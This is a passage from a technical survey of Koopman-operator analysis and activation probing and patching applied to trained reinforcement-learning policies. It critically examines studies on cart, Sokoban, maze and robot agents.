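They discard any pair whose residual exceeds a chosen tolerance ε. If the sums converge as the data grow, every remaining eigenvalue lies in the spectrum of some operator within about ε of K. A prediction n steps ahead may still have an error proportional to nε, so a residual of 10% gives little assurance beyond the first few steps.

On the cart's run from 5, the eigenvalue 0.733 has a residual of 9.7%, while the false oscillation has a residual of only 3.7% and would pass a tolerance of 5%. Its residual is low because large early values dominate the sums, and during the first four steps the complex number g(s) does turn by 12° to 20° per step. The turning almost stops once the cart reaches 1, and on the states from 1 inwards the false oscillation has a residual of 23%. An analyst should therefore compute residuals separately for the regions that matter,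 such as the neighbourhood of the goal.

Colbrook and colleagues recommend a second set of data for a different reason. When the library has as many functions as there are samples, the model can fit every sample perfectly, so the residuals are zero even if the eigenvalues are inaccurate. They therefore choose the library with one set and compute the residuals on the other.

The fitted matrix can also miss parts of the spectrum, a fault that *Avoiding spectral pollution for transfer operators using residuals* (2025) calls spectral invisibility, and discarding bad eigenvalues does not recover them. Colbrook and colleagues look for the missing parts by laying a grid over the complex plane and finding the library function with the smallest residual at each grid point. Regions where that residual is low may contain missing parts of the spectrum.

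### Motion without separate frequencies

Some systems have a continuous range of frequencies and no eigenfunctions to represent them. For example, suppose points circle a centre, and each step turns a point by an angle equal to its distance ρ from the centre. If θ is the point's angular position, one step multiplies the observable exp(iθ) by exp(iρ). This factor varies from circle to circle, so no single eigenvalue fits. A finite matrix has only finitely many eigenvalues, so it replaces the continuous range with a few separate frequencies, which shift when the library changes.

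Colbrook and colleagues describe such continuous spectra as a generic feature of chaotic and turbulent flow. The walking policies that Young and Pugeault tested produced chaotic motion, so a list of frequencies fitted to a trained robot's motion is somewhat suspect. Colbrook and colleagues can estimate a smoothed version of the continuous spectrum, but only for motion that preserves volume or some other measure. A robot that loses energy could meet this condition only once it has settled into its long-run motion.

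More data does not always help either. *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (2024) constructs classes of systems for which no algorithm is guaranteed to find the Koopman spectrum, even from infinite data, and no randomised algorithm has more than a 50% chance of converging to it. These are worst cases, which an analyst who knows more about a particular system may be able to rule out.

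### Agents with more than one destination

The clipped cart has one resting point and an exact linear model. Suppose instead that an agent parks at whichever of two marks is nearer, −1 or 1, and that its position follows

dx/dt = x − x³.

It can also balance at 0, but the slightest push sends it to one of the marks. The variable y = 1/x² − 1 follows the linear equation dy/dt = −2y. But y is zero at both marks, so its value doesn't show which one has been reached, and it is infinite at 0. The sign of x distinguishes the marks and never changes during a run, but it jumps at 0.

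Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023), in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets*, prove that no cleverer choice would avoid this. They consider a connected region with these properties:

- every path stays within a bounded part of the region and does not approach a missing edge;
- the paths have more than one possible long-run destination, such as a resting point or a repeating cycle;
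- the destinations can be counted, so there is no continuous line of them.

Any set of continuous observables that follows a finite linear rule must then take the same values at all the destinations. In a linear system, the starting points that share a destination form a closed set, which includes its own boundary. If continuous observables took different values at different destinations, the starting points for each destination would also form a closed set in the original system. But a connected region cannot be divided into separate closed pieces. In the example, the points that lead to 1 are the positive numbers, and their boundary, 0, leads elsewhere.

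The theorem needs these conditions. In *Koopman Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria*, Arathoon and Kvalheim (2023) constructed smooth systems in two or more dimensions that have any finite number of isolated resting points and an exact finite linear model. This disproved the claim in earlier papers that several isolated resting points always rule out such a model. The theorem does not apply to their examples because some of the paths run off to infinity. They also point out that two or more stable resting points do rule out such a model, as does a path that leads from one resting point to another. An agent that moves around a bounded room and parks in one of several places therefore has no exact finite linear model.

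Liu and colleagues extend the result to models learned from data. With enough samples at short enough intervals, no continuous function that distinguishes two destinations can fit the data exactly. A function that fits imperfectly can still distinguish them by changing steeply near the boundary. Mezić and colleagues did this for the Duffing oscillator, using an approximate eigenfunction with an eigenvalue close to 1. Its sign showed which resting point each starting point led to, although they needed 10,000 samples and a large library for reliable results.

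Shah and Cortés (2026), in *Learning the Omega-Limit Partition from Approximate Koopman Invariants*, turn this into a method for fitting a separate model for each destination. They look for observables that barely change over one step, group states with similar values, and merge groups if the system often moves between them. They then leave out states close to the boundaries. The errors below are averages relative to the true state:

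| System | Model | Error after 50 steps | Error after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator | One per destination | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Duffing oscillator | Single | 10% | 26% |
| Oscillator with two stable cycles | One per destination | 0.92% | 0.45% |
| Oscillator with two stable cycles | Single | 7.1% | 12% |

These averages cover only starting points that the method assigned to the correct destination, which leaves out some of the hardest cases near the boundary. States near the boundary also affect the fit. When Shah and Cortés kept them in the Duffing data, only 0.14% of the data were in the wrong group, but one of the two models had a growing mode and 24 of 50 predictions diverged. Someone reading that model's eigenvalues would have concluded that the system was unstable around a point where it reliably comes to rest.

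## Koopman analysis of trained policies

The clipped cart gave three eigenvalues for one policy, depending on where the cart started. Researchers who fit Koopman models to trained agents still compare eigenvalues between stages of training, training algorithms and networks. Most of them use the form z′ = Az + Ba, in which A should describe how the environment changes by itself and B should describe the effect of the actions. Whether a fit separates these two effects depends on how the agent chose its actions during the recording.

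### Agents at different stages of training

In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control*, Redman (2026) trained 25 agents with each of two algorithms, PPO and A2C, on three standard tasks. At each checkpoint, Redman recorded 100 trials, joined each state to several earlier ones by delay embedding, and fitted A and B using DMD with control, with actions encoded as one-hot vectors.

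| | CartPole | Acrobot | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs of training | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Epochs between checkpoints | 200 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Longest trial, in steps | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Delays | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Share of variation kept by the truncation | 95% | 99% | 99% |

Redman then computed two numbers from each fit. One is the largest magnitude among the eigenvalues of A. The other is the rank of the controllability matrix,

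[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B],

where n is the length of z. Its columns are the directions in which an action can move z after one step, two steps and so on. If the rank is n, some sequence of actions can take the linear model to any z. Redman rescales the rank so that this case scores 1.

On CartPole, PPO and A2C had similar rewards, eigenvalues and ranks after 200 epochs. From then on, PPO agents earned more, and their largest eigenvalue was closer to 1 in magnitude. The rank rose during training with both algorithms. PPO also did better on LunarLander, where its largest eigenvalue was smaller and its rank higher, while A2C's eigenvalue and rank improved early and then stalled. On Acrobot, A2C reached a reward of about −300 within 2,000 epochs as its largest eigenvalue fell quickly. PPO improved more slowly but finished ahead, and its largest eigenvalue fell further and its rank rose more.

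The eigenvalue fell as performance improved on all three tasks, but Redman interprets the fall differently depending on the task. He takes it as a sign of more stable motion on CartPole and LunarLander, but of less stable motion on Acrobot, where the agent needs a brief burst of movement to swing the arm above the line. In a linear model, however, a smaller eigenvalue means faster decay whatever the task.

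Part of the pattern may come from how trials end. A CartPole trial stops when the pole leans too far, so recordings of poor agents mostly show falling poles, while recordings of good agents mostly show upright ones. The eigenvalue may therefore repeat much of what the reward already measures, which is how many steps the pole stays up.

Redman also assumes that agents that perform well are not chaotic, and that a list of eigenvalues can therefore describe their motion. This may hold on these three tasks, but the walking policies that Young and Pugeault tested perform well and are chaotic.

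### Does a moving eigenvalue predict the reward?

A2C's reward on CartPole hardly changed during the first 1,000 epochs, but towards the end of that period the largest eigenvalue fell and the rank rose. Redman suspected that the agents were improving in a way the reward did not show, and trained A2C agents for another 1,000 epochs. The reward began to rise after epoch 1,000 and was much higher by epoch 1,600. Redman suggests that the largest eigenvalue and the rank can act as hidden progress measures, quantities that change while performance looks flat.

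The extra training came after the hypothesis, which counts in Redman's favor. Still, this is one forecast, and predicting that reward will rise with more training is often right for an agent that has not yet learned its task. In addition, the flat curve shows the median reward, which would have stayed the same even if the best 40% of trials had started to last twice as long and raised the average.

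To confirm the claim, researchers would have to fix a rule in advance, such as "a fall of a given size over two checkpoints means a higher reward within 400 epochs", and apply it to new agents. They can already test the claim more sharply by comparing the 25 agents per algorithm individually instead of averaging them, because the agents whose eigenvalues fell earliest should also be those whose rewards rose earliest. The rule should also predict better than signals that are easier to compute, such as the average length of a trial or how random the policy's choices still are. Researchers should also count the false alarms, meaning agents whose measures improved but whose reward never did.

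### Separating the environment from the policy

Both of Redman's measures are properties of the fitted A and B, so their meaning depends on whether the fit can tell the two apart. As the previous section showed, it cannot do so for the cart near the mark, where every pair with A − 0.618B = 0.382 fits perfectly. The pair A = 0.382, B = 0 gives the environment all the credit for bringing the cart back, while A = 0, B = −0.618 gives it all to the actions. The truth, A = 1 and B = 1, is on the same line. *Dynamic mode decomposition with control* uses a pseudo-inverse, which returns the pair closest to zero. For a rule a = −ks that is

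A = (1 − k)/(1 + k²), B = −kA.

Both depend on k, which belongs to the policy. Suppose training gradually strengthens a weak rule:

| Policy | Return from s = 1 | Closed-loop factor | Fitted A | Fitted B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = −0.2s | −2.89 | 0.8 | 0.769 | −0.154 |
| a = −0.4s | −1.81 | 0.6 | 0.517 | −0.207 |
| a = −0.618s | −1.62 | 0.382 | 0.276 | −0.171 |

The fitted A falls as the return improves, although the cart's true A is 1 in every row. Redman accepted only models with a mean squared reconstruction error below 0.01, but that check would not catch this problem because all three fits are perfect.

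Control engineers have long dealt with this difficulty. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019) notes that identification is not feasible under constant feedback without an outside disturbance. According to *Finite Time Identification in Unstable Linear Systems* (2017), A and B remain ambiguous even if the analyst knows the feedback rule exactly, but recording the system under several randomly chosen rules resolves the ambiguity. For the cart, two rules are enough. The rule a = −0.618s gives A − 0.618B = 0.382, the rule a = −0.5s gives A − 0.5B = 0.5, and only A = B = 1 satisfies both. Redman's checkpoints are different policies in the same environment, so pooling their recordings might also resolve the ambiguity.

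In *Closed-loop Koopman operator approximation*, Dahdah and Forbes (2023) use knowledge of the controller to fit Koopman models of the closed loop and the controlled system together. They tested this on a real inverted pendulum. When the controller is a trained network, anyone with its weights has the same knowledge. The recorded data must still contain some variation that the controller does not determine.

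Random actions, like the small random pushes suggested earlier for the cart, are the most reliable source of such variation. PPO and A2C agents assign probabilities to their actions, so sampling from these would help, but Redman does not report whether the recorded agents sampled or always took the most probable action. Sampling also adds less variation as an agent favors one action more strongly. For a choice between two actions, the random part has a variance of 0.25 at 50:50 and about 0.01 at 99:1. Truncation can then discard the remaining random variation. If the random part of the cart's pushes makes up less than 5% of the variation in the combined table of positions and actions, a fit that keeps 95% of that variation drops it and again gives an A of about 0.276.

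Nonlinearity in the policy also helps separate A from B. On its run from 5, the cart pushes at full strength from several different positions, which breaks the fixed ratio between action and position. Redman's agents choose from short lists of actions, so their choices cannot be exactly proportional to the state. If an agent pushes left or right according to the sign of a weighted sum, and that sum is normally distributed, a straight line accounts for 64% of the variation in its choices. The other 36% can help separate A from B. Redman's fits therefore probably avoid the complete failure seen with the cart, even if the agents never sampled their actions.

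In a Koopman model, however, a better library can undo this advantage. If the observable c = clip(s, −1.618, 1.618) is added to the cart's library, the library can express the action exactly, as −0.618c, in every state. The rule s′ = s − 0.618c, which omits the action, then fits every recording as well as s′ = s + a does. The more closely the library can reproduce the policy, the harder it is to separate the policy's effect from the environment's using the recordings.

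Delays help only if they are in the policy. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) restates that closed-loop recordings are informative without any added signal if the controller's order or delay is high enough relative to the system's. For example, if the agent responds to the cart's previous position instead of its current one, the fit recovers A = B = 1. But if the analyst adds the previous position to z, the action is again proportional to one of the measurements and the ambiguity returns. Redman's delays are in z, so they do not provide the missing variation.

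CartPole allows a direct check of whether Redman's fits isolated the environment, because its equations are public. A trial ends once the pole leans by 12 degrees, and within that range the motion is almost linear. With no control, a small lean grows by about 8% per time step, so a correct A has an eigenvalue of about 1.08 whichever agent moves the cart. The controllability matrix of the linearised equations has full rank. If the fits had isolated the environment, neither measure should have changed much during training. Both did, so on this task they must partly reflect the policy or the particular data it produced.

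Redman reasons that different behaviors expose different aspects of the environment's nonlinear motion. This is plausible for Acrobot, where the arm swings through large angles, and for LunarLander, where the craft touches the ground, but it explains little on CartPole. The action coding is another complication. Its entries always add up to 1, so the columns of B for "left" and "right" can share a constant drift that the agent cannot switch off, and the rank may count this drift as an extra direction of control.

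To study only the motion, one can leave out the actions and fit ordinary DMD to the states, which needs no separation, but the resulting eigenvalues do not identify the policy. For example, a cart with a motor four times as strong, under the rule a = −0.1545s, also closes 61.8% of the distance at each step. In *SALSA-RL*, Li and Maulik (2025) make the same point about agents in general, so they study how the actions change over time. Their network encodes each action as a vector z and updates it by z′ = z + Mz, where the matrix M depends on the state. They call the update locally stable if every eigenvalue of M has a magnitude below 1. This test is wrong because the update multiplies z by I + M. An eigenvalue of 0.5 passes, even though z then grows by half at each step along the corresponding direction.

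### A walking robot that follows commands

In *Safe Navigation of Bipedal Robots via Koopman Operator-Based Model Predictive Control*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2024) avoided the ambiguity by treating the robot and its policy as one system and using the velocity command as the input instead. They had trained the policy with PPO to make a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid walk. It receives a target velocity and sets the angles of 12 joints.

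The data came from 150 runs of 150 seconds each, with a new random command every half-second. Because the commands did not depend on what the robot was doing, the data are enough to distinguish A from B. B describes how the walking robot responds to a command, and the policy contributes to both matrices.

The model tracks only the robot's position, heading and velocities. Its library adds powers, products, sines and cosines of these six variables. The errors below combine all six, although their units differ, and each step lasts half a second:

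| Model | Error after one step | Error after 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Koopman | 0.170 | 0.37 |
| Linear, without a library | 0.182 | 0.52 |
| Neural network with two layers of 32 units | 0.189 | 0.55 |

Adding products of states and commands to the library reduced the one-step heading error from 0.138 to 0.116 radians. In the form Az + Ba, a command has the same effect in every state, which is not quite true of a turning robot. Kim and colleagues still kept this simpler form because it fits the standard set-up and gives the planner linear constraints.

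The planner chooses commands that follow a rough route while avoiding obstacles at known positions. The robot strayed from a square path by an average of 3.9 cm with the Koopman model and 5.8 cm with the linear model. In two mazes, it reached the goal in 80% and 100% of attempts with the Koopman model, and in 40% and 20% with the linear model. In two corridors, both models had the same success rate, 75% in the first and 80% in the second.

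Kim and colleagues sampled only five pairs of start and goal per environment, so the maze results may rest on very few attempts. A run counted as a success if the robot arrived in time, even if it bumped into a wall on the way, so the success rate is a weak measure of safety. The prediction errors are better evidence than the maze results that the model captures how this robot moves when it receives a command. The model can't be used to explain why the policy bends a particular knee at a particular moment, because its variables don't include the joints.

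### A bound on the effect of new conditions

Termehchi and colleagues use a Koopman model to estimate how much a trained agent's behavior could change in an environment unlike the one it trained in. They write the average state as

x′ = Kx + w,

where K comes from DMD and the disturbance w stands for the changed conditions. The H∞ norm is the largest factor by which the system amplifies a disturbance at any frequency ω:

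‖T‖ = max over ω of ‖(exp(iω)I − K)⁻¹‖.

If the disturbance is at most γ in size at every frequency, their theorem bounds the change in the average state by ‖T‖γ. They extend this bound to the return by assuming, among other things, that both environments start from the same average state, that the reward changes at a limited rate as the state and action change, and that states stay within a limited average distance of their mean.

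Their example is a drone that provides wireless coverage to 20 users moving around a 100-metre square. From 60,000 time steps of data, they calculated norms of 2,914 for an agent trained with SAC and 14,545 for one trained with PPO, and concluded that changed conditions would affect the SAC agent less. When they then changed the users' speed, the radio noise and the air's absorption of the signal in simulation, the PPO agent's reward changed more.

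The theorem requires K to be stable, meaning that all its eigenvalues have magnitudes below 1. For a single variable with x′ = 1.1x + w, which is unstable, the formula gives a norm of 1/(1.1 − 1) = 10, but a single disturbance of size 1 grows past 10 within 25 further steps and keeps growing. For both agents, all five eigenvalues that Termehchi and colleagues list are slightly above 1 in magnitude. The excesses may be estimation errors, but the bound does not hold for these matrices.

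SAC's reported norm also conflicts with its eigenvalues. The norm must be at least 1 divided by the distance from any eigenvalue to the unit circle. One of SAC's eigenvalues, 1.0000035 + 0.0016401i, is only 0.0000048 outside that circle, so SAC's norm must be at least 206,000, about 70 times the reported value. For PPO, the same calculation gives at least 12,500, which is compatible with the reported 14,545. A calculation that checked too few frequencies could have missed SAC's narrow peak. SAC would have the larger norm unless PPO's reported norm is also far too low, so the theory does not support the ranking.

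Even a correct norm would describe the agents only in part. The state consists of the positions of the drone and the 20 users, and the users walk the same way whichever agent flies the drone, so most of K describes the users. The agents observe only positions, which radio noise and absorption do not affect. When only these two factors change, the drone flies as before and the reward drops because fewer signals get through. The disturbance w is then zero, so the norm cannot explain any difference between the agents. The simulations are still direct evidence that SAC's reward held up better in this task, but the two agents also differed in network size and discount factor.

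### Comparing recurrent agents

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, apply the same equation to the inside of an agent. Here z comes from the activity of a recurrent network's hidden units, and the input is what the agent observes. A describes how the activity evolves by itself, and B how observations change it. Two networks may do the same thing with their units in a different order, so the method first looks for the rotation or reflection C that best aligns them:

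min over C of Σᵢ ‖C A₁ⁱB₁ − A₂ⁱB₂‖².

With this C, it then compares the two A matrices and the two B matrices separately.

Ordinary DMD with control does badly when the recording covers only part of a system, because an input can act on the unrecorded part first and reach the recorded part later. Huang and colleagues instead use subspace identification, which infers hidden variables from past inputs and measurements. They tested both methods on simulated 20-dimensional systems with only two dimensions recorded, scoring how well the distances grouped systems with the same true A or B, where 1 is perfect. The subspace method scored 0.94 for A and 0.83 for B, compared with 0.68 and 0.19 for ordinary DMD with control.

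They then trained 15 agents to find the source of an odor in a simulated wind. The best five succeeded in 20% to 65% of test episodes, and the worst five never did. The best agents responded to observations more similarly than the worst did, but the A matrices did not differ significantly between the groups. The singular values of B fell more slowly in the best agents, which suggests that observations influenced more dimensions of their activity.

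An agent that never finds the odor may also encounter fewer and less varied smells. If each network's data came from its own episodes, part of the difference in B could reflect what the agents sensed. Feedback through the environment is also a problem, because each observation depends on the agent's previous action and therefore on the network's earlier activity. *Regression techniques for subspace-based black-box state-space system identification* (2013) explains that most standard subspace methods give biased estimates in closed loop, because feedback makes the input correlate with the noise. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two parts can be intractable when the input is a linear function of the state.

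The analyst can disconnect the trained networks from the environment and give them all the same sequence of observations. The inputs then no longer depend on each network's activity or differ between agents. A sequence recorded from one successful agent would be more realistic than random numbers, which could push the networks into states they never reach during the task.

Mai and Clarke (2026), in *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA*, used the method on 100 agents that controlled simulated robots. Each agent was built around a reservoir, a recurrent network whose internal connections stay fixed, and only the policy that reads the reservoir's activity learns. The connections followed several different patterns, some modelled on the modular structure of brains.

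Returns varied widely, from 221 to 3,010 on Hopper, but differences in wiring between reservoirs did not predict differences in return. Across all 4,950 pairs of reservoirs, the rank correlation between the two was at most 0.012 in absolute value on each of three tasks. Each reservoir had only one training run, so chance variation in training may account for some of the spread.

Mai and Clarke also compared the ten best and ten worst agents on Swimmer, a snake-like robot. The subspace method became unstable and produced distances above a million, so they went back to ordinary DMD with control. The best agents had more similar A matrices, and the worst had more scattered B matrices. Mai and Clarke conclude that successful reservoirs converge on optimal autonomous dynamics.

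Training cannot have caused such convergence, because it never changes a reservoir's connections. The similarity could come from which reservoirs reached the top ten, or from the inputs they received, since agents that swim well produce similar sequences of observations. One of those inputs is the agent's previous action, which the policy computed from the reservoir's previous activity. To the extent that this action is a linear function of that activity, the fit is ambiguous in the same way as for the cart, and the fitted A may include part of the policy that training changed.

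## Probing and altering the network's internal activations

The two networks given earlier for the clipped cart rule choose the same action at every position, but their hidden layers contain different information about the position. When the cart is at 3 or 5, both hidden units of the two-unit network output zero, so its hidden layer does not distinguish the two positions. In the four-unit network, the first unit outputs 3 when the cart is at 3 and 5 when it is at 5. An analyst can find such differences by recording a network's activations, which are the outputs of its hidden units, and can then change those activations.

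### Reading a variable and changing it

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict something the analyst has labelled. If h is the list of activations in one layer, the probe for a number is

ŷ = w·h + b,

and a probe for categories computes one such sum per category and picks the largest. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), which uses probes to monitor robots as they work, describes the usual procedure: feed recorded observations through the policy, store each layer's activations, pair them with labels and fit the weights.

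A probe can succeed on a variable that has no effect on the action. Call the four units of the larger cart network h₁ to h₄, where h₁ = R(s) and h₂ = R(−s). Their sum, h₁ + h₂, is exactly the cart's distance from the mark, so a probe for distance makes no errors. But the network computes

a = −0.618h₁ + 0.618h₂ + 0.618h₃ − 0.618h₄.

Adding 0.5 to both h₁ and h₂ raises the decoded distance by 1 and leaves the action unchanged.

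In an activation intervention, the analyst runs the network up to some layer, replaces that layer's activations h with an altered h′, for example by adding a vector to h, and lets the remaining layers compute the action as usual. Unlike input perturbation, this leaves the input unchanged.

Interventions can also mislead. The difference h₁ − h₂ gives the cart's position. At s = 1, adding 0.5 to h₁ and subtracting 0.5 from h₂ moves the decoded position to 2, but the action becomes −1.236, a harder push than the policy ever makes. The edit left h₃ at zero and made h₂ negative, a combination that no real position produces. Copying all four activations from a run at s = 2 gives the correct action, −1. Researchers call this method activation patching, or resampling.

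### A Sokoban agent without a planner

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that solves 97.3% of new four-box levels. It has no built-in model of the game or search procedure, yet it does better on harder levels if it has to stand still for a few steps first. The researchers wanted to know whether the agent had learned to plan, which they define as forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating their consequences and acting on the result.

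The network has three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of an 8 × 8 board. It updates all three layers three times before each move, in rounds called ticks. Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would be stored square by square, and probed for whether the agent will step onto a square again and from which direction, and whether it will push a box off the square and which way. Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right or never. The labels come from what the agent does in the rest of the game.

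The probes were trained on 3,000 games. The table below gives their F1 scores on new games. F1 combines the share of a probe's predictions for a category that are right with the share of that category's members it finds. The scores are averaged over the five categories so that the very common "never" doesn't dominate. The last column gives the scores of probes that received the board itself.

| Concept | Squares the probe reads | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Board only |
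|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next approach | 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next approach | 9 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Next box push | 1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Next box push | 9 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat because its only input is what the square holds, such as a wall or a box, while the network's 32 numbers for that square can combine information from the whole board. Probing an untrained network of the same design would show how much of the advantage comes from learning. Bush and colleagues do something close to this by probing checkpoints from the first 50 million of 250 million training steps, and the scores rise over that period.

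They also tested a rival idea, that the network stores a list of its next moves. Probes that read an entire layer predicted the action several steps ahead only slightly better than probes that read the board, so the researchers rejected this idea. These probes would have missed a list encoded nonlinearly.

### How the plan develops

Decoding every square gives a map of arrows, and the researchers watched this map change from tick to tick. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. When a route turned out to be blocked, another replaced it. When the researchers removed a wall during a game to open a shortcut, the arrows switched to it in some levels but not others.

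These are selected examples, but across 1,000 games in which the agent had to wait for five steps, the arrows matched its later behavior better with each of the 15 extra ticks. This shows that the agent settles on a course of action while it waits, but not that it compares alternatives.

Another test used a corridor with a box and a target at the far end. A second target lay in the entrance with a box beside it, and the obvious first move, pushing that box onto its target, sealed the corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no waiting steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. A search working backward from the far end would take longer in longer corridors, but so would any computation that passes information from square to square.

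### Steering the agent with probe vectors

To test whether the network uses these arrows, Bush and colleagues added a probe's weights for category k to the activations at a chosen square:

g′ = g + wₖ.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. They added the "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. A trial succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route, which it would not normally take.

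| Intervention | Vector | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | Trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | Trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of similar size sometimes worked, possibly because almost any disturbance on the short route can divert the agent from it. Their success varied widely from one vector to another, with standard deviations of over 30 percentage points for the agent's route. The trained vectors were more successful and far more consistent.

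The best layer for reading a concept can differ from the best layer for changing it. One-square probes read box pushes most accurately in layer 2, but changing a box's route worked best in layer 3. The contrast was sharper in another 200 corridor levels, none of which the agent could solve without waiting. In layer 2, adding the vector for walking into the corridor was highly successful, but adding the vector for pushing the box out of the way worked no better than a random vector.

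Together, the interventions are strong evidence that the decoded routes guide the agent. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it rests mainly on the researchers' reading of example maps.

### Path channels and the weights that extend them

A probe's weights show where a plan can be read, but not how the network builds it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies this in another network of the same design, trained for two billion steps. Each layer's 32 numbers per square form 32 grids, called channels, for a total of 96. The researchers inspected all of them and found that many could be read without a probe. For instance, a "box right" channel is strongly active on squares from which a box will later move right.

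Of the 96 channels, 59 were classed as path channels. Of these, 20 track boxes, 10 track the agent and 29 mix several directions. Of the other 37 channels, 8 hold the next action, 8 mostly mark targets and 21 have no clear meaning.

The planning process they describe depends on kernels, the small tables of weights through which each square affects its neighbours at the next tick:

1. The first kernels activate path channels beside boxes and targets.
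2. Plan-extension kernels copy that activation one square further, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Straight extensions have larger weights than turns, so a route turns mainly when it can't go straight on.
3. Walls produce negative values. The same kernels carry these back along the route and erase it, which lets another route take over.
4. Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger wins.

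The researchers first tested the labels by erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the 37 other channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

Next, they edited channels to make the agent take a different action, and compared the success rates with those of probes:

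| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels that feed the output | 99.7% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The first row is weak evidence of planning, since edits next to the output are almost bound to work. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a predictive rather than causal representation, because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. That conclusion fits the results for the agent's movements, but for boxes the probe did nearly as well as the channels.

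Tests of individual mechanisms support the account better. In one level, turning the negative values at a wall positive made the network plan a route through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change stopped a neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold distant moves, but in only 48.9% for channels that hold imminent moves. Deleting the kernels between "box down" and "box right" left two competing routes active at the same time.

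The account also suggested how to fix the network's failures on large boards. The network had trained on 10 × 10 boards, and on much larger ones the activation faded before a route was complete. With the weights that carry the plan forward multiplied by 1.2, the agent could solve zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide, up from 15. With a multiplier of 1.4, the plan for one large level got stuck in a loop.

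### Cheese or corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) had earlier used interventions to study an agent's aims. The agent had learned to reach cheese that always lay in the top-right 5 × 5 squares of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. Three distances in the maze predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, while always predicting "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time.

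The network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations about halfway through. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of these channels were active around the cheese. They replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from other mazes and checked the agent's most likely action at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, this action changed in 40% of 200 mazes. It changed in 11% when the cheese was in the same place, so the channels also carry other information that affects the agent's action.

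Setting just one of the 32,768 activations to 5.5 often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this control, the researchers took the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step towards a chosen square. It averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At a constant 0.647 per step, the agent would follow a ten-step path without deviating only 1.3% of the time. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track it.

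A value map of the training mazes could not have shown whether the agent was heading for the cheese or the top-right corner, because the cheese was always near that corner and high values there would fit either aim. The edits show that the agent's route depends on an internal record of where the cheese is, since the picture of the maze stayed the same. They don't show that reaching the cheese is its only aim. Subtracting the activations associated with cheese made the agent less likely to go to it, but adding them had no effect. Adding the activations associated with the corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting them did not make it less likely.

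Taufeeque and colleagues found a preference in their Sokoban agent that does not match its reward. The reward penalizes every step, so a correct value function favors the shorter of two otherwise equal routes. When they gave the network two partly built routes for a box, 13 and 7 squares long and each two squares from completion, it chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one still needed two, it chose the shorter. The network apparently favors whichever route connects first, which is usually the shorter one because routes grow a square at a time. The test used only one specially constructed level, but a map of the critic's values would not have suggested trying it.

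### Robots and continuous control

The activations of the Sokoban and maze networks form a grid that matches the board, which makes them unusually easy to read. Bush and colleagues doubt that this would hold for the plain networks that control simulated robots, where an analyst would have to probe a whole layer at once.

In *SleepWalking*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) probed a walking policy trained by reinforcement learning. The robot has no camera and must infer the terrain from how its body moves. During training, an extra output had to reconstruct physical quantities, including the terrain, from the network's memory. The finished controller doesn't use that output, but probes could still recover the information up to the last layer before the action. The memory's terrain information is unsurprising given the extra training task, but finding it so close to the action is more informative.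 Testing whether the robot uses this information would require altering it in the network's activations and checking whether the steps change.

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) reports more than 775,000 patching interventions on three models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot-arm movements. Such models learn largely from demonstrations, but the method would apply equally to a policy trained on rewards. The researchers copied activations between scenes in which the requested object was in different places, and measured how far the planned path moved:

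E = ⟨τ_patch − τ₀, τ_ref − τ₀⟩ / ‖τ_ref − τ₀‖².

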